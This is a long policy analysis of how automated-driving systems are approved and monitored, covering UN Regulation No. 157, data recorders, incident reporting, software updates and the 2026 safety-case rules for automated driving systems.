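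According to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, BMW and Mercedes were the only companies offering level 3 in Germany, and both have now turned to more capable level 2 systems. Stellantis shelved its own level 3 system in 2025, according to S&P Global.

TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* cites costs, limited usability and changes among suppliers, but also regulation that limits where such systems can operate. Regulation explains only part of the pause. The UN rule has allowed 130 km/h since January 2023, and neither Mercedes nor BMW offered more than 95 km/h. Mercedes itself chose to require a vehicle ahead and a temperature above 4°C, which the rule doesn't, presumably because it couldn't yet show that the system was safe without those conditions. The requirement that faster systems change lanes during an emergency stop may have added to the cost, but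 electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) gives a simpler explanation, that the technology is expensive and drivers can rarely use it.

### Great Britain's second check

Great Britain accepts UN approvals but decides separately whether a car counts as self-driving. The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* requires the Secretary of State to keep a list of vehicles that can safely and lawfully drive themselves in at least some circumstances. Listed vehicles fall under a special insurance framework. Only vehicles on the list can be registered as self-driving, according to the guidance for the *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme*.

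Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, which the British approval authority updated in May 2026, explains how it reviews cars approved under Regulation No. 157. A car whose ODD includes the United Kingdom should normally qualify, but the agency examines each approval for:

- evidence that the car can comply with British traffic rules;
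- evidence of sufficient validation in Great Britain;
- any sign that the approval contradicts the agency's own interpretation of the regulation;
- instructions for downloading the car's automated-driving log, and how long the car keeps the data.

If the manufacturer wants to add the function to existing cars through a software update, it must also explain how it will obtain the owner's consent and tell owners to inform their insurers.

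The first two checks make up for a foreign authority's limited knowledge of British roads and traffic law. The check on interpretation is harder to reconcile with the UK's duty to recognise approvals. The agency says its review does not affect that duty, and formally that is true, because the car may still be sold. But the approval does little for a buyer who can't legally use the function. Other countries could do the same, and if each insisted on its own reading of the regulation, a single approval would no longer give access to many markets.

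The agency has not yet had to defend a refusal in public. *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022) still lists no vehicles. A British law passed in 2024 sets out a new authorisation procedure, which is not yet in force.

### Evidence that outsiders can't see

In August 2022, someone asked KBA for everything it held on the Mercedes approval, especially the evidence of safety. KBA refused the whole request (*Herausgabe sämtlicher Dokumente*, 2023). It accepted that the documents were official information, but found that they described the system in enough detail for competitors to save development costs by using them. It also said that blacking out passages would make the documents meaningless and that the public interest did not outweigh the company's interest in secrecy.

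That is a fair reason to withhold circuit diagrams and control strategies, but a weaker one to withhold the speeds at which the authority tested the car or the acceptance criteria that the manufacturer had to meet. Annex 4 already requires a short summary for the approval, and an authority could publish a similar summary of its tests. When KBA extended the approval in 2024, TÜV Rheinland called Mercedes a technological pioneer in a press release but didn't report which situations were difficult for the car.

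A dispute over Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) shows why access to safety files matters. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, provisionally approved the system on 10 April 2026, according to Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency. The system is driver assistance, not ALKS, and was approved under an EU procedure for new technologies. But as with ALKS approvals, the authority had to judge a complex system largely from the manufacturer's file. Tesla asked for the safety file to remain sealed, as Popa (2026) reported in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*.

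Tesla had given RDW its own published safety statistics. Independent researchers told Reuters that the figures amounted to misleading marketing (NL Times, *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process*, 2026). Two days later, RDW replied that Tesla had not provided misleading data (NL Times, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*, 2026). RDW may well be right, since it had evidence that the researchers lacked, but nobody outside the process can compare the published statistics with the rest of the file.

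### Choosing the authority

Manufacturers can apply to any authority that grants approvals under the regulation, so mutual recognition gives them an incentive to look for a lenient one, and may give authorities an incentive to be lenient to attract applicants. Mercedes applied to the authority in its own country, KBA, which also helps to define national and international technical requirements, according to its *Automated / Fully Automated Driving*. An authority that helped write a rule probably understands it better than most, though it may also be slow to notice the rule's faults.

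Competent authorities have disagreed sharply over Tesla's supervised self-driving system. Reuters' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026) quoted emails in which Dutch and Nordic officials worried about speeding, icy roads and drivers who bypass the safeguards against phone use. A Swedish investigator was "quite surprised" that the system could exceed speed limits, according to The Next Web's *Tesla's FSD rollout in Europe runs into the regulator scepticism*. However, EVwire reported that Denmark's road authority said it did not recognise the criticisms attributed to it. Denmark and Estonia allowed the system on the grounds that the driver remains responsible, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-driving Tech in Europe over Speeding Concerns*.

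Tesla also pressed the authority, RDW, during its review of the system, according to internal emails described in *Tesla FSD in Europa* (Schröder, 2026). Companies often push officials to hurry, and pressure alone doesn't show that RDW lowered its standards. But an authority is more vulnerable to pressure if the applicant can credibly threaten to go elsewhere.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), objected that an EU committee might authorise hands-off driving behind closed doors based on one national decision. But other governments have more say here than they would over a UN approval. Under Regulation No. 157, Sweden would have to accept an approval before complaining about it, whereas each government can decide for now whether to recognise the Dutch approval. Seven EU countries had allowed the system by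 October, according to Auto Bild's *Bekommt Teslas FSD (überwacht) die EU-Zustimmung?*. EU-wide approval needs a qualified majority, and the committee may vote on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

But Regulation No. 157 would also have left less room for dispute. It requires the system to obey traffic rules, so an authority that approved an ALKS with a setting for speeding would violate it, and other countries could show this without seeing the confidential file. Precise requirements limit the damage that a lenient authority can do. They help much less with questions such as whether the hazard analysis was thorough enough, because only the authority that inspected the analysis can answer them.

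### Correcting an approval

Under the 1958 Agreement, the country that granted a faulty approval is responsible for withdrawing it, even though its own judgement is in question. Other countries need evidence of non-conformity before they can impose a temporary ban, and the manufacturer holds much of that evidence.

Authorities usually have milder options. After German carmakers' diesel cheating was discovered, KBA ordered manufacturers to remove illegal software and approved a recall only if it would restore conformity. In November 2026, RDW accepted Tesla's request to reduce the maximum margin by which its system could exceed speed limits from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*).

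Sweden's transport administration had expected its government to support EU approval only if Tesla removed the speeding function altogether, according to Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026). The Swedish Transport Agency, which has the vote, said it was still forming a position. The coming vote probably gave Tesla a stronger reason to change the system than the small chance of losing its Dutch approval. An ALKS manufacturer faces no such vote once one authority has approved its system.

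## Records, reports and software changes after approval

Regulation No. 157 requires a log in every car, reports of critical incidents, and an identifier that links the car's software to its approval, so that authorities can check how approved cars behave on the road.

### The log in every car

The log is officially called the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). The driver can't switch on the lane-keeping system unless the log is working. Paragraph 8 of the 01 series, in the GlobalAutoRegs text, sets out what the car must record.

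| Occurrence | What the log must distinguish |
|---|---|
| Activation | – |
| Deactivation | Off switch; steering; accelerating or braking while holding the wheel |
| Transition demand | Planned event; unplanned event; driver unavailable; driver absent or unbuckled; system failure; driver's use of the brake, accelerator or indicator |
| Reduction or suppression of the driver's input | – |
| Emergency manoeuvre | Start and end |
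| Minimum risk manoeuvre (MRM) | Start |
| Severe failure | Failure of the system or of the vehicle |
| Collision | Collision that the car detects; trigger signal from the crash recorder |
| Lane change or intentional lane crossing | Start and end; for a lane change, also its abortion |

Each entry has a date and a time to the second, which may be off by up to one second. If several entries have the same time, the log must show their order. It must also be possible to identify the software the car was running. Records of routine lane changes would soon fill the memory, so the car generally has to keep them only if the lane change happened in the 30 seconds before something more serious, such as a collision.

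The regulation sets no minimum number of entries that the memory must hold. Once the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest. According to a footnote, GRVA was considering a figure of 2,500 time stamps, equivalent to six months of use at about 14 a day. A car that made 40 entries a day would fill the same memory in nine weeks, so a driver who had to answer for an incident three months later might find the evidence overwritten.

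The log in a car or van must remain readable after an impact as severe as those in the UN's frontal and side crash tests, and after the main power supply fails. The manufacturer must also provide "adequate protection" against tampering, such as erasing data. The paragraph that requires this contains no specific tampering test, so the manufacturer demonstrates the protection to the technical service.

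### An ignored warning, as the log records it

Suppose a driver switches the system on, and 17 minutes later the car reaches a stretch of motorway without lane markings. The driver doesn't respond to the transition demand and the car stops. The minimum log could look like this:

| Date and time (UTC) | Occurrence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2026/11/12 07:41:03 | Activation | – |
| 2026/11/12 07:58:20 | Transition demand | Unplanned event |
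| 2026/11/12 07:58:30 | MRM begins | – |

An investigator can establish that the system was driving from 07:41:03 and that nobody had taken over when the minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) began. The reason given for the transition demand also shows that the car wasn't reacting to a system failure or to a driver it had already found unavailable.

But missing lane markings, fog and roadworks all count as unplanned events, so the log doesn't show which one the car encountered. It also doesn't show the car's speed, whether the warning became stronger after four seconds, or whether the driver was asleep, ill or reading. If each time stamp can be wrong by a second in either direction, the last two recorded events were between 8 and 12 seconds apart, so the log alone can't prove that the car waited the required 10 seconds.

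The log doesn't have to show when the car stopped, because the listed reasons for deactivation don't include the end of an MRM. If a truck hits the stationary car a minute later, it isn't clear that the car must record the collision, because the recording duty applies "upon activation of the system" and the system is off by then.

The most serious gap is that an investigator can't tell from the log whether the system's demand that the driver take over came too late. The log records what the system did, but not what its sensors detected or why the software reacted as it did.

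### What the crash recorder adds

The event data recorder (EDR), which has its own rule in UN Regulation No. 160, stores measurements such as speed and braking from the seconds around a crash. It shows how the car moved, while the DSSAD shows who was driving. Investigators must be able to download the EDR data together with the DSSAD entries from the 30 seconds before the EDR was triggered. If there are no such entries, the download must include the automated system's last activation or deactivation since the car was switched on.

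The event data recorder doesn't store the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, or the date and time, according to the text on EUR-Lex. Where national law requires it, the accompanying log entries also omit dates and clock times and give only the number of seconds before the trigger, which is enough to reconstruct a crash without identifying the journey.

Chen and Hynd (2025) point out in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* that EDRs typically record only crashes severe enough to deploy the airbags, which may exclude a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. Under Regulation No. 157, the log would still contain an entry for such a collision if the car detected it, but it would not record speed or braking.

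EDRs may also store too little data. American recorders had to keep only the last five seconds before a crash, at two readings a second, according to an NHTSA research summary. A car travelling at 130 km/h covers 181 metres in that time. If it crashed at the end of an MRM from that speed, a five-second recording would begin after the car had started to brake and miss the whole period in which the driver could have responded to the warning. NHTSA's final rule, *Event Data Recorders*, extends the required recording to 20 seconds at ten readings a second. In May 2026 the agency delayed the change and decided to phase it in over four years, according to the law firm Venable's newsletter, *The On-Ramp* (2026).

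### Have such data settled responsibility?

Governments have become more cautious about what the log is for. In March 2021, *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* (Doherty, 2021) described the aim of the UN group on both recorders as providing data that could "establish the cause of any crash" and identify the status of the system and the driver. By September 2022, the group had settled on monitoring safety and identifying when the system was in control. According to UNECE, GRVA agreed that people could also use the data to decide liability, but that this wasn't the main goal. The narrower aim suits the Regulation No. 157 log better, because that log can rarely establish the cause of a crash.

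Knowing who was in control can still decide a case. Chen and Hynd explain that in Great Britain, if a record showed that the automated system was driving, the company behind it would be liable instead of the person in the driver's seat. A case where the driver ignored a warning is less straightforward, because the system was in control throughout but the driver failed to respond, which was the one thing the law still required of them.

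Carmakers have sold so few level 3 cars that no prominent investigation seems to have depended on an ALKS log yet. Investigators have more experience with driver assistance. In May 2026, according to UNECE's summary, Britain's Department for Transport presented the UN group with data from an investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The car had given a five-second alert, then an eight-second alert, and finally an instruction to put hands on the wheel. A recorder that kept only the last five seconds before the collision would have missed the first alert. NTSB's *Response NHTSA NPRM Event Data Recorders* says the US regulator's proposed rule wouldn't allow a full understanding of crashes involving driver assistance.

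The Cruise crash in San Francisco shows that even good recordings help an authority only if it sees them. The car's cameras filmed the event, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the company first showed it footage that ended before the car dragged the pedestrian. Cruise said it had shown the full video.

### Reporting incidents

Annex 4 of Regulation No. 157 requires the manufacturer to monitor safety-relevant incidents that the active system causes, correct safety gaps that appear in use, and report critical incidents, such as a collision with another road user, to the authority. But the manufacturer is the first to judge whether its own system caused an incident, and it has an obvious interest in deciding that the system did not.

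The 2026 rules on automated driving systems (ADS) turn this duty into "in-service monitoring and reporting". Sidley explains that manufacturers must investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them and use what they learn to refine their hazard analysis. For instance, if a crash contradicts an assumption in the safety case, the manufacturer should revise the safety case as well as repair the car.

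Annex 3 of Regulation No. 185 lists the reportable occurrences, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Besides collisions, the drafts and guidance cover:

- driving outside the operational design domain (ODD);
- failing to reach a mitigated risk condition when one is necessary;
- systematic or repeated departures from the driving requirements, which GlobalAutoRegs describes;
- cybersecurity threats to safety-relevant control units, including threats that haven't yet caused harm, as in the wording proposed on GlobalAutoRegs;
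- maintenance problems, such as a repairer not following the manufacturer's instructions.

The guidance has separate templates for urgent and periodic reports, GlobalAutoRegs notes.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected to the thresholds for "critical" and "significant" occurrences. It told NHTSA that "medical attention" could include getting a bandage at a pharmacy, and that a car might need towing only because a minor bump had broken a sensor. Both examples are plausible, but a fault that causes a slight injury can also cause a fatal one, and a regulator that receives reports only of serious injuries will learn of the fault later. The Alliance's complaint about duplicate reports is stronger. NHTSA already requires incident reports on automated driving, and in 2026 it sought approval to renew that requirement in a streamlined form. Two systems with different thresholds would make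 the figures harder to compare.

Trucks and buses also pose a technical problem, because the reporting thresholds refer to the EDR's trigger, and in heavy vehicles a sudden deceleration or the vehicle's last stop can trigger the recorder too. The industry associations OICA and CLEPA called these triggers unreliable signs of a crash in a paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), and proposed using airbag deployment or a new independent trigger alongside collision detection.

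Crashes are rare, so the European Commission has studied earlier warning signs. It tested measures such as following distance on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, the American study of everyday driving. According to UNECE, following distance scored 0.883 for distinguishing crashes from normal driving, which means it would rank a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The measure is useful for spotting a trend across a fleet, but if it were used to flag single events, most of its alarms would be false because normal driving is so much more common than crashing.

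### The dispute over what to record

The ADS rules also require the car to log more than time-stamped entries. It must store continuous measurements around a triggering event such as a collision, including vehicle movements and sensor information, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a correction in April 2026 made camera images mandatory from seven seconds before the event to seven seconds after it. Those images could often show an investigator whether lane markings were missing or a pedestrian was visible.

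Authorities and industry negotiated these requirements through competing papers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Commission proposed in November 2025 that a short time to collision should also trigger recording. That month the United Kingdom also listed unresolved data elements, and CLEPA and OICA filed their own amendments. In late January the Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom proposed joint amendments to both ADS texts. Industry commented on the recording intervals on 3 February, and the group had an agreed text the next day, according to the papers in GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders and Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026).

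The group left near misses for its next phase. According to UNECE, it first wanted to clarify the concept and what such data would contribute to safety. Caution is also practical, because a sensitive trigger could fill the memory with harmless events. But the authority might learn as much about the system from a car avoiding a child by half a metre as from a collision, and it may never see the images.

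The group was updating the EDR rules for ordinary cars at the same time. Regulators wanted ten readings a second to reconstruct accidents, while industry objected to the burden of recording more than two. At 130 km/h, a car travels 18 metres between readings at two a second and 3.6 metres at ten. The March 2026 notes on UNECE record that the group adopted ten, but according to GlobalAutoRegs, the recording rate was still in square brackets as unsettled text in June. GlobalAutoRegs' *Subgroup on EDR* (2026) reports that industry wanted the new requirements to apply from 2031 and the Commission from 2029. GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026) lists fire-resistant storage among the points the group had not resolved in February.

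Regulation No. 157 still requires the older log. In January 2026, Sweden's representative asked GRVA whether it would align that log with the new provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*. Until it does, two self-driving cars on the same motorway could keep very different records.

### Who can read the data

Regulation No. 157 requires the log to be readable through the car's standard diagnostic port, with instructions from the manufacturer. It leaves it to national law to decide who may read the log, so police, insurers and owners may have access in one country but not in another, even though the car has the same approval in both.

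Draft guidance on the ADS rules allows manufacturers to store the data on or off the vehicle, as long as people can retrieve it through an interface based on a public standard. Users should also be able to see on the car's display when the system was switched on and off, though data protection law may restrict access to the exact times, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A copy on a company server would survive a fire that destroyed the car, but a driver accused of causing a crash would then depend on the manufacturer for evidence that might show its system was at fault.

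The camera images create a new privacy problem because they can show passers-by and number plates. Recording only around a triggering event limits this problem, and privacy is one good reason not to make the trigger too sensitive.

The Alliance instead warned that safety cases, incident reports and DSSAD data together could create an "unprecedented legal burden". American courts allow the parties to a lawsuit to demand large amounts of each other's evidence. The Alliance asked that internal safety analyses be protected from use as admissions in court. Engineers may well write more candidly if a plaintiff can't quote every doubt they record. That reasoning doesn't apply to the DSSAD log, which contains facts about a particular journey and may be the driver's only defence.

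### Software updates

A car may run different software a month after its approval. Regulation No. 157 therefore requires the manufacturer to hold an approval under UN Regulation No. 156, which covers the company's process for managing updates. That process must determine whether an update affects anything an authority has approved.

The manufacturer assigns an identifier, the R157SWIN, to the software relevant to Regulation No. 157, which links that software to a particular approval. The approval form includes the identifier and how to read it. If the car doesn't store it, the manufacturer must declare the software versions to the authority instead.

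The manufacturer must notify the authority of every modification to the approved vehicle type. The authority then has three options:

| Procedure | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Revision | The documents change, but the authority considers appreciable adverse effects unlikely |
| Extension | The change needs further tests or inspections, or alters information on the approval form |
| New approval | The authority decides, after consulting the manufacturer, that the change requires one |

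Since the identifier is on the form, a new identifier means at least an extension. (The condition for a revision also requires that "the foot controls still meet the requirements", which looks like a leftover from another regulation.)

Regulation No. 156 requires a new identifier only when a change leads to an extension or a new approval, so two versions of the software can have the same R157SWIN if the change between them seemed minor. If that change causes a crash, the log may not show which version was running, and the investigator will need the manufacturer's update records.

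This procedure suits an occasional large change, such as Mercedes' move from 60 to 95 km/h, much better than frequent updates to a system based on machine learning. Engineers can often show that a change to conventional lane-change code can't affect emergency braking, but retraining a single neural network can alter both behaviours, so it is hard to know which tests to repeat. The ADS drafting group has put "system updates and thresholds" on its list of future work, according to UNECE.

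A car that kept learning on the road would be even harder to fit into these rules. Each car would gradually diverge from the approved type, with no update for the manufacturer to report and no new identifier in the log. A manufacturer can avoid this by training the system centrally and sending every car the same tested version.

In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" for companies, which would cover their data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring. According to UNECE, authorities would then not have to approve each updated model again. This would make frequent updates practical. But a company with good procedures can still release a bad model, and the authority might learn of it only from the incident reports.

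Japan raised a related problem the same month with end-to-end systems, in which one AI model performs the whole driving task from perception to decision. UNECE's summary of Japan's paper mentions difficulties in reproducing the system's behaviour and finding the root cause of an accident. Such a model may not produce a separate list of detected objects for the car to record. Investigators could try replaying the crash through the model, but they would need the exact version that was running and all of its sensor inputs. The manufacturer may be the only one with them.

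## The 2026 rules and the move from fixed numbers to a safety case

Regulation No. 157 can define a dangerous cut-in with one formula because motorways lack most of what makes driving complicated. Traffic on each side moves in one direction, nobody should be on foot, and the common dangers can be listed in a short table. In a city, the right speed often depends on what might happen next.

### Why fixed numbers did not work beyond the motorway

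A parked van that might hide a pedestrian shows the difficulty. Suppose the rules required the car always to be able to stop for someone who stepped out, and assumed the same 0.35-second delay and 6 m/s² braking as the cut-in formula. If the pedestrian appears d metres ahead, the highest permissible speed v (in metres per second) satisfies d = 0.35v + v²/12.

| Distance at which the pedestrian appears (m) | Highest permissible speed (km/h) |
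|---|---|
| 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 21 |
| 10 | 33 |
| 15 | 41 |

Someone can step out when the car is only 2 metres away, so a strict version of this rule would limit the car to 12 km/h beside every parked van. Careful drivers instead might pass at 40 km/h on an empty street at night and at 15 km/h outside a school, and they slow down if a ball rolls into the road. Drafters could write some of these cues into a regulation, but they could never list them all.

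Many of the older rule's other numbers make sense only if somebody is in the driver's seat. For example, the 10-second wait after a transition demand and the two signs of availability required every 30 seconds cannot be applied to a driverless taxi.

Slow amendment was another problem. Allowing higher speeds and lane changes on the same type of road took from July 2020 to January 2023. At that pace, allowing ten city manoeuvres one after another would take until around 2048.

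French officials had seen some of this before Regulation No. 157 went to a vote. *Automated driving safety validation* (2020), a paper from the French transport and energy directorates (DGITM and DGEC), criticised a focus on motorway cars as not forward-looking enough. It called for widely accepted high-level safety rules and an efficient way to validate systems that don't have a driver as the fallback.

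### FRAV, VMAD and the joint group

GRVA had split the general work between FRAV, which wrote functional requirements, and VMAD, which wrote validation methods. By March 2020, FRAV had held two full meetings alongside VMAD's, with more than 100 experts, and had reached consensus on high-level requirements, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Revised Framework document on automated/autonomous vehicles* (2019).

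VMAD addressed the validation problem by combining several kinds of evidence, since none would be enough alone. DGITM's *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023) describes this "multi-pillar approach" of audits, simulation, track tests and tests in real traffic. VMAD proposed the second version of its master document on the method in June 2022. According to UNECE, FRAV completed its own guidelines in November 2023 with a section on how users interact with the system, and that section also became a basis for the rule on driver assistance.

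The two sets of guidelines then became one document, GlobalAutoRegs' *Guidelines and recommendations for ADS safety requirements, assessments and test methods* (2024). To become requirements, the guidelines had to give authorities grounds for refusing a bad system. The joint ADS group took over in 2024 and began the conversion with a table of draft provisions, proposals and comments, dated July 2024 and listed by UNECE. Subgroups worked on different parts in parallel, and in September the carmakers' association OICA urged them to synchronise their work, according to UNECE. GRVA had a consolidated draft of the common provisions by June 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and the vote followed a year later.

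Estimates of how long the work took depend on the starting point. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives five years for the work on the drafts, while Sidley gives roughly ten. Canada's delegate also went back a decade, to the ACSF group on steering and a WP.29 group on intelligent transport systems.

### How the two texts are built

In March 2026 the ADS group's Japanese co-chair told WP.29 that the drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to GlobalAutoRegs. UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 share most of their technical content but number it differently:

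| Content | Regulation No. 185 | GTR No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| What the ADS must do: driving, and interaction with users | Section 6 | Section 4 |
| What the manufacturer must do: safety management, test environments, safety case | Section 7 | Section 5 |
| How an assessor checks both | Section 8 | Section 6 |
| Events the manufacturer must report | Annex 3 | Annex 1 |

In November 2026, the drafters proposed corrections to the GTR, which UNECE lists, because one of its annexes mistakenly used the UN Regulation's paragraph numbers.

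*UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) explains that the central duty combines two tests used in Regulation No. 157, freedom from unreasonable safety risk and comparison with a competent and careful human driver. The guidance sorts the more specific driving duties by situation: nominal, when nothing unusual is happening; critical, when a collision threatens; and failure, when part of the system or vehicle has stopped working. The same general duties apply to motorway pile-ups and city junctions, with no separate formula for each.

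The rules still contain some numbers, such as the 4 m/s² threshold for a fallback and the 7 seconds of camera images on either side of a recorded event. But neither defines how safely the system must drive overall.

### Auditing the company

As under Regulation No. 157, the authority audits the manufacturer's safety management system, which includes a written safety policy. Under the draft guidance published by UNECE, the authority checks that this policy covers the company's safety principles and objectives, the risks inherent in its work, its organisational structure, evidence of its commitment to safety, and how it engages employees in a safety culture.

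Last July's edits to the guidance show how hard such things are to audit. One proposal changed the description of a requirement from ensuring "effective communication channels" to the existence of communication channels. Another replaced the expectation that competence should be actively developed through structured training with a reference to the existence and maintenance of training plans.

The new wording is easier to apply consistently, because an auditor in any country can ask to see a training plan. But it is also a weaker requirement, because a company can have an excellent plan and still leave its engineers untrained, and an auditor who checks only for the plan won't notice. Problems that such an audit misses have to be found through the safety case and the tests.

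### The safety case and its evidence

A safety case consists of "claims, arguments, and supporting evidence", according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's blog post. A claim is a statement about the system, such as that it gives way to trams. The evidence might be test results, and the argument explains why they are enough to support the claim. Under the UN Regulation, the authority reviews the case. Under the GTR, a designated assessor may do so, depending on the country.

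The safety case also has to cover faults. An amendment to the GTR from June 2026, published by GlobalAutoRegs, requires the manufacturer to describe how each feature responds to a fault. The feature might switch to a fallback, rely on redundancy (a second unit of the same kind) or diversity (a different kind of unit), or stop offering some automated functions.

Manufacturers draw their evidence from virtual, track and road tests. Simulation can cover huge numbers of situations, including ones too dangerous to stage, but its accuracy is limited by its models. Track tests use the real car in a few controlled situations. Road tests expose the car to situations nobody anticipated, though rarely to the emergencies that matter most. Because each method has different weaknesses, using all three gives stronger evidence than doing three times as much of one.

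Most of the test volume comes from simulation, so the rules also cover the simulation tools. UN News (2026) reports that test environments, including virtual tools, must meet strict credibility criteria. Two weeks before the vote, the drafters added a paragraph to the GTR requiring manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. A toolchain is the set of connected programs that simulate the car, its sensors and the traffic. For example, if a toolchain models the effect of rain on tyres but not on cameras, its results can support a claim about braking distance in rain but not a claim about detecting pedestrians in rain.

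The assessor can then check some of the results independently. The older rule specifies which track tests the authority must run and roughly how many hours it must drive. Under the same June amendments to the GTR, its provisions on confirmatory track testing apply only when somebody conducts such a test or a country requires one. This leaves room for American self-certification, but adopting the GTR's text doesn't by itself guarantee an independent test.

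### One duty, from sentence to audit finding

Sidley quotes several duties, including that the ADS "shall not cause a collision". The following example uses invented figures to show how an authority could apply that duty. A company wants approval for a driverless taxi in a city district with a 30 km/h limit, and the taxi's operational design domain (ODD) includes rain.

The company has to decide what "cause" includes before it can claim anything. A proposal for the guidance, published by GlobalAutoRegs, removed "collision" as an example of a failure to meet the driving requirements because the ADS doesn't cause every collision it is in, and some are unavoidable, such as when a road user suddenly appears. This is true, but a company could classify almost any pedestrian as having suddenly appeared, so the assessor will want claims that specify distances and speeds.

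| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Duty | The ADS must not cause a collision |
| Claim | At 30 km/h, the taxi stops for any pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle 9 m or more ahead |
| Argument | The taxi starts to brake 0.4 s after the pedestrian becomes visible and decelerates at 7 m/s², so it stops within 8.3 m |
| Evidence | 50,000 simulated encounters, 40 track runs with a dummy pedestrian, and logs from road tests |
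| Confirmatory test | On a wet track, the assessor measures a deceleration of only 5 m/s² |
| Finding | In the wet the taxi needs 10.3 m. With 9 m available, it hits the dummy at about 13 km/h, so the evidence doesn't support the claim in rain |

The simulated encounters may all have been correct for a dry road, but nobody had validated the toolchain's tyre model in the wet. Documenting the toolchain's limitations should have revealed this, and a good assessor would have asked about it before starting track tests.

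The company could now make the taxi slow to 27 km/h in rain, so that it would stop within 9 metres, or remove rain from the ODD. It could also argue that the finding is irrelevant, because a competent and careful human would have hit the pedestrian too. At 30 km/h, a driver with the 1.15-second reaction time of the first model driver in Regulation No. 157 would travel 9.6 metres before starting to brake. That driver would hit the pedestrian at full speed, much faster than the taxi's 13 km/h.

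The assessor could reply that a careful driver would have noticed the van and slowed down beforehand. To stop within 9 metres on that surface, a driver with the same reaction time would have to be travelling no faster than 19 km/h. Whether the taxi has breached the duty therefore depends less on its brakes than on how far ahead the assessor expects a careful driver to anticipate hazards.

The guidance doesn't settle what a competent and careful driver would do. Under a July 2026 proposal on GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers should explain how they determine this, taking national differences into account, and "no single approach is presumed better". They may compare the system with a reference driver, judge its behaviour directly, or combine approaches. If they use data on real drivers, they should select and interpret it appropriately. An assessor can reject a poor explanation, but has no official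 model driver to use instead.

SAE International proposed guidance, published by GlobalAutoRegs, that calls for a root cause analysis after a collision during the manufacturer's road tests or the assessor's confirmatory tests. If the ADS contributed to the collision, the manufacturer would have to show before approval how it has dealt with the causes. In the example, engineers could trace the collision to an assumption about grip, but they might struggle to do the same for an end-to-end AI system. Japan has proposed that the drafters identify the issues such systems raise, then discuss whether the systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the text.

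A formula like the one for cut-ins would have made the dispute much shorter. The assessor would have measured a time, compared it with a threshold and recorded a pass or a fail. But the drafters would first have had to write a formula for hidden pedestrians.

### The guidance document

Because these duties are so general, much of their practical meaning is in the Guidance and Interpretation Document, which follows the structure of the regulations and suggests what evidence would satisfy each requirement. According to UNECE, the drafters dealt with nearly 60 change requests at a single meeting in Brussels in July 2026.

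The guidance document, which WP.29 has yet to adopt, is meant to support the rules "without introducing new obligations", as GlobalAutoRegs puts it. That makes it easier to update than a treaty text. It also means an authority can depart from the guidance without breaching the regulation, and a manufacturer can't lose an approval merely for ignoring an example. If two authorities disagree about what a careful driver would do near a parked van, the guidance may help them discuss the question, but it can't settle it.

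GRVA has therefore also set up a workshop on implementation, which first met on 15 October 2026 and may run until November 2028. Canada, France and Japan chair it, and the secretaries come from OICA and the TÜV Association, which represents testing companies. The participants will deal with the first applications, so they should find the unclear passages quickly. The workshop can recommend interpretations and propose amendments. A separate task force on exchanging information about test scenarios holds its first meeting on 17 December. Sharing scenarios would probably make assessments more consistent than relying on a common written text does.

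### The case for the safety-case approach

The main advantage is that the rules don't have to anticipate a vehicle's design. A company that uses an unusual sensor or builds a bus without a steering wheel can argue that its design is safe without waiting for an amendment. Siddartha Khastgir, who heads safe-autonomy research at Warwick, praised the rules for being technology-neutral and "use-case agnostic" in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). He expects uniform requirements to prevent the fragmented approaches that have confused developers and given them extra work.

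The approach also makes the manufacturer, which knows the system best, responsible for identifying dangers. Under a numerical rule, a manufacturer that passes the prescribed tests has little reason to look for dangers the drafters missed. A safety case is incomplete until the manufacturer has looked for them, and the management system requires it to keep looking once the cars are on the road.

A numerical standard for overall safety would also be nearly impossible to check before sale. If the rules permitted one death per 100 million miles, close to the American rate for ordinary traffic, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death, all with the same software, to show with 95% confidence that its system was below the limit. No prototype fleet could drive that far. The only practical alternative before approval is an argument built from smaller, testable claims.

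The EU had reached a similar view in its own rules for fully automated vehicles. According to their preamble on EUR-Lex, the complexity of these systems makes it necessary to "supplement" performance requirements and tests with the manufacturer's safety documentation.

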